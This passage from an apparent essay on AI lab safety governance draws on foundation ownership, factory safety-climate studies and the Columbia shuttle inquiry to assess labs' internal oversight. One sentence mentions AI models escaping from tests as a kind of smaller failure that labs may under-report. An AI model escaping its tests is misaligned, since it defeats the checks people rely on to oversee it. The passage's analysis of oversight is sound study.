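The finding that managers are replaced less often is ambiguous too. It may mean that the owner takes a long view, or that nobody is strong enough to remove a poor chief executive. A stable team could preserve a lab's norms for decades, but the people who guard its mission are supposed to be able to dismiss a leader who misleads them.

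Selection affects the Danish evidence as well. Philea (2026), an association of European foundations, expects foundation owners to remain fairly rare because founders have to give up private wealth permanently. Founders who do that are unusual, and their companies may have been well run and managed for the long term before any foundation owned them. Their sacrifice does make their intentions more credible than most. Anthropic's founders have made a generous pledge to give away most of their stakes, but they still hold the shares for now.

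### Safety climate and accident rates

Researchers who study safety culture in factories, building sites and hospitals have enough injuries to count, which AI researchers do not. Psychologists usually measure safety climate, meaning employees' shared view of how much their managers really care about safety. They ask staff, for example, whether a supervisor would stop a job that looked dangerous even if it was behind schedule, and compare the answers with injury records.

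Meta-analyses of such studies find that better safety climates go with fewer accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) compared personal traits with features of the workplace and found that a work group's shared safety climate had the strongest link to accidents and injuries. This supports treating culture as a property of the group and not only as the attitudes of its individual members.

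It is less clear whether a poor safety climate causes injuries or injuries worsen the climate. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague hurt rate their employer's safety lower, which would produce a correlation even if climate prevented no injuries. But *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (Clarke, 2006) found that the link was most dependable in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards. Overall, the research supports a real but modest effect. Among the parts of climate that Beus and colleagues examined, the most reliable predictor of injuries was whether workers thought management was committed to safety, which fits the view that leaders' beliefs matter partly through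 how staff perceive them.

This is hard to apply to AI labs because the worst accidents are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab with a good culture has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a lab with a poor culture has a 3% chance. The first has a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the second has a 74% chance. A decade without one is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely at the first lab, so it is weak evidence of a good culture. Labs also have smaller failures, such as models escaping from tests, but they decide how many of these to report, and a lab that looks harder for them will find more.

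Nobody outside the labs has comparable survey data either. The Future of Life Institute's best practices include an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but its evidence on reporting culture includes no such survey from any of the nine companies. Running one would cost a lab almost nothing, and asking the same questions every year and publishing the results would show whether the answers changed after a dismissal, a reorganisation or a stock market listing.

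AI labs also differ from building sites in who gets hurt. A scaffolder who ignores a safety rule may fall, so self-interest supports safety norms on a building site. At an AI lab, self-interest often works against them, because strangers bear most of the danger and a researcher who skips a test may own shares that rise when the model ships on time.

### The loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its report that August, concluded that NASA's organisational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

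Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, although the design requirements did not allow it. Because earlier flights had come home safely, managers began to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's last flight, engineers worried about the wing asked for images of it in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The investigators found that engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. NASA was also under pressure to finish its part of the International Space Station by a set date.

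The investigators blamed NASA's culture but recommended a structural change, because they did not expect a better culture to last without one. They proposed an independent technical authority that would own the engineering requirements and decide on every waiver. It would have no responsibility for schedules or budgets, and its money would come from NASA headquarters, not from the shuttle programme it was checking. NASA had set up a central safety office after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but safety staff still depended on the programmes for much of their funding, and by 2003 the old habits had returned.

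By that standard, the labs' arrangements look weak. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework described a dedicated executive for AI risk in any detail, and that it was unclear whether this officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. At NASA, combining those roles was a large part of the problem. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its internal Safety Advisory Group, which would give the group something closer to the authority the Columbia investigators wanted. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee relies on staff from the company it oversees, much as NASA's safety office relied on money from the programmes.

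An AI lab would find the remedy harder to adopt than NASA did. The foam broke a written requirement, so an independent engineer could point to the rule and refuse a waiver. For many of the risks that worry AI researchers, nobody yet knows what the requirement should be or how to test for it. NASA could also fund its checkers from headquarters instead of from any single programme's budget, whereas all of a lab's money ultimately comes from selling its models. And NASA, unlike an AI lab, had no rivals that might release a competing product within weeks. Its managers felt strong pressure to keep to a schedule, but the agency and the politicians overseeing it had set that schedule and could change it.
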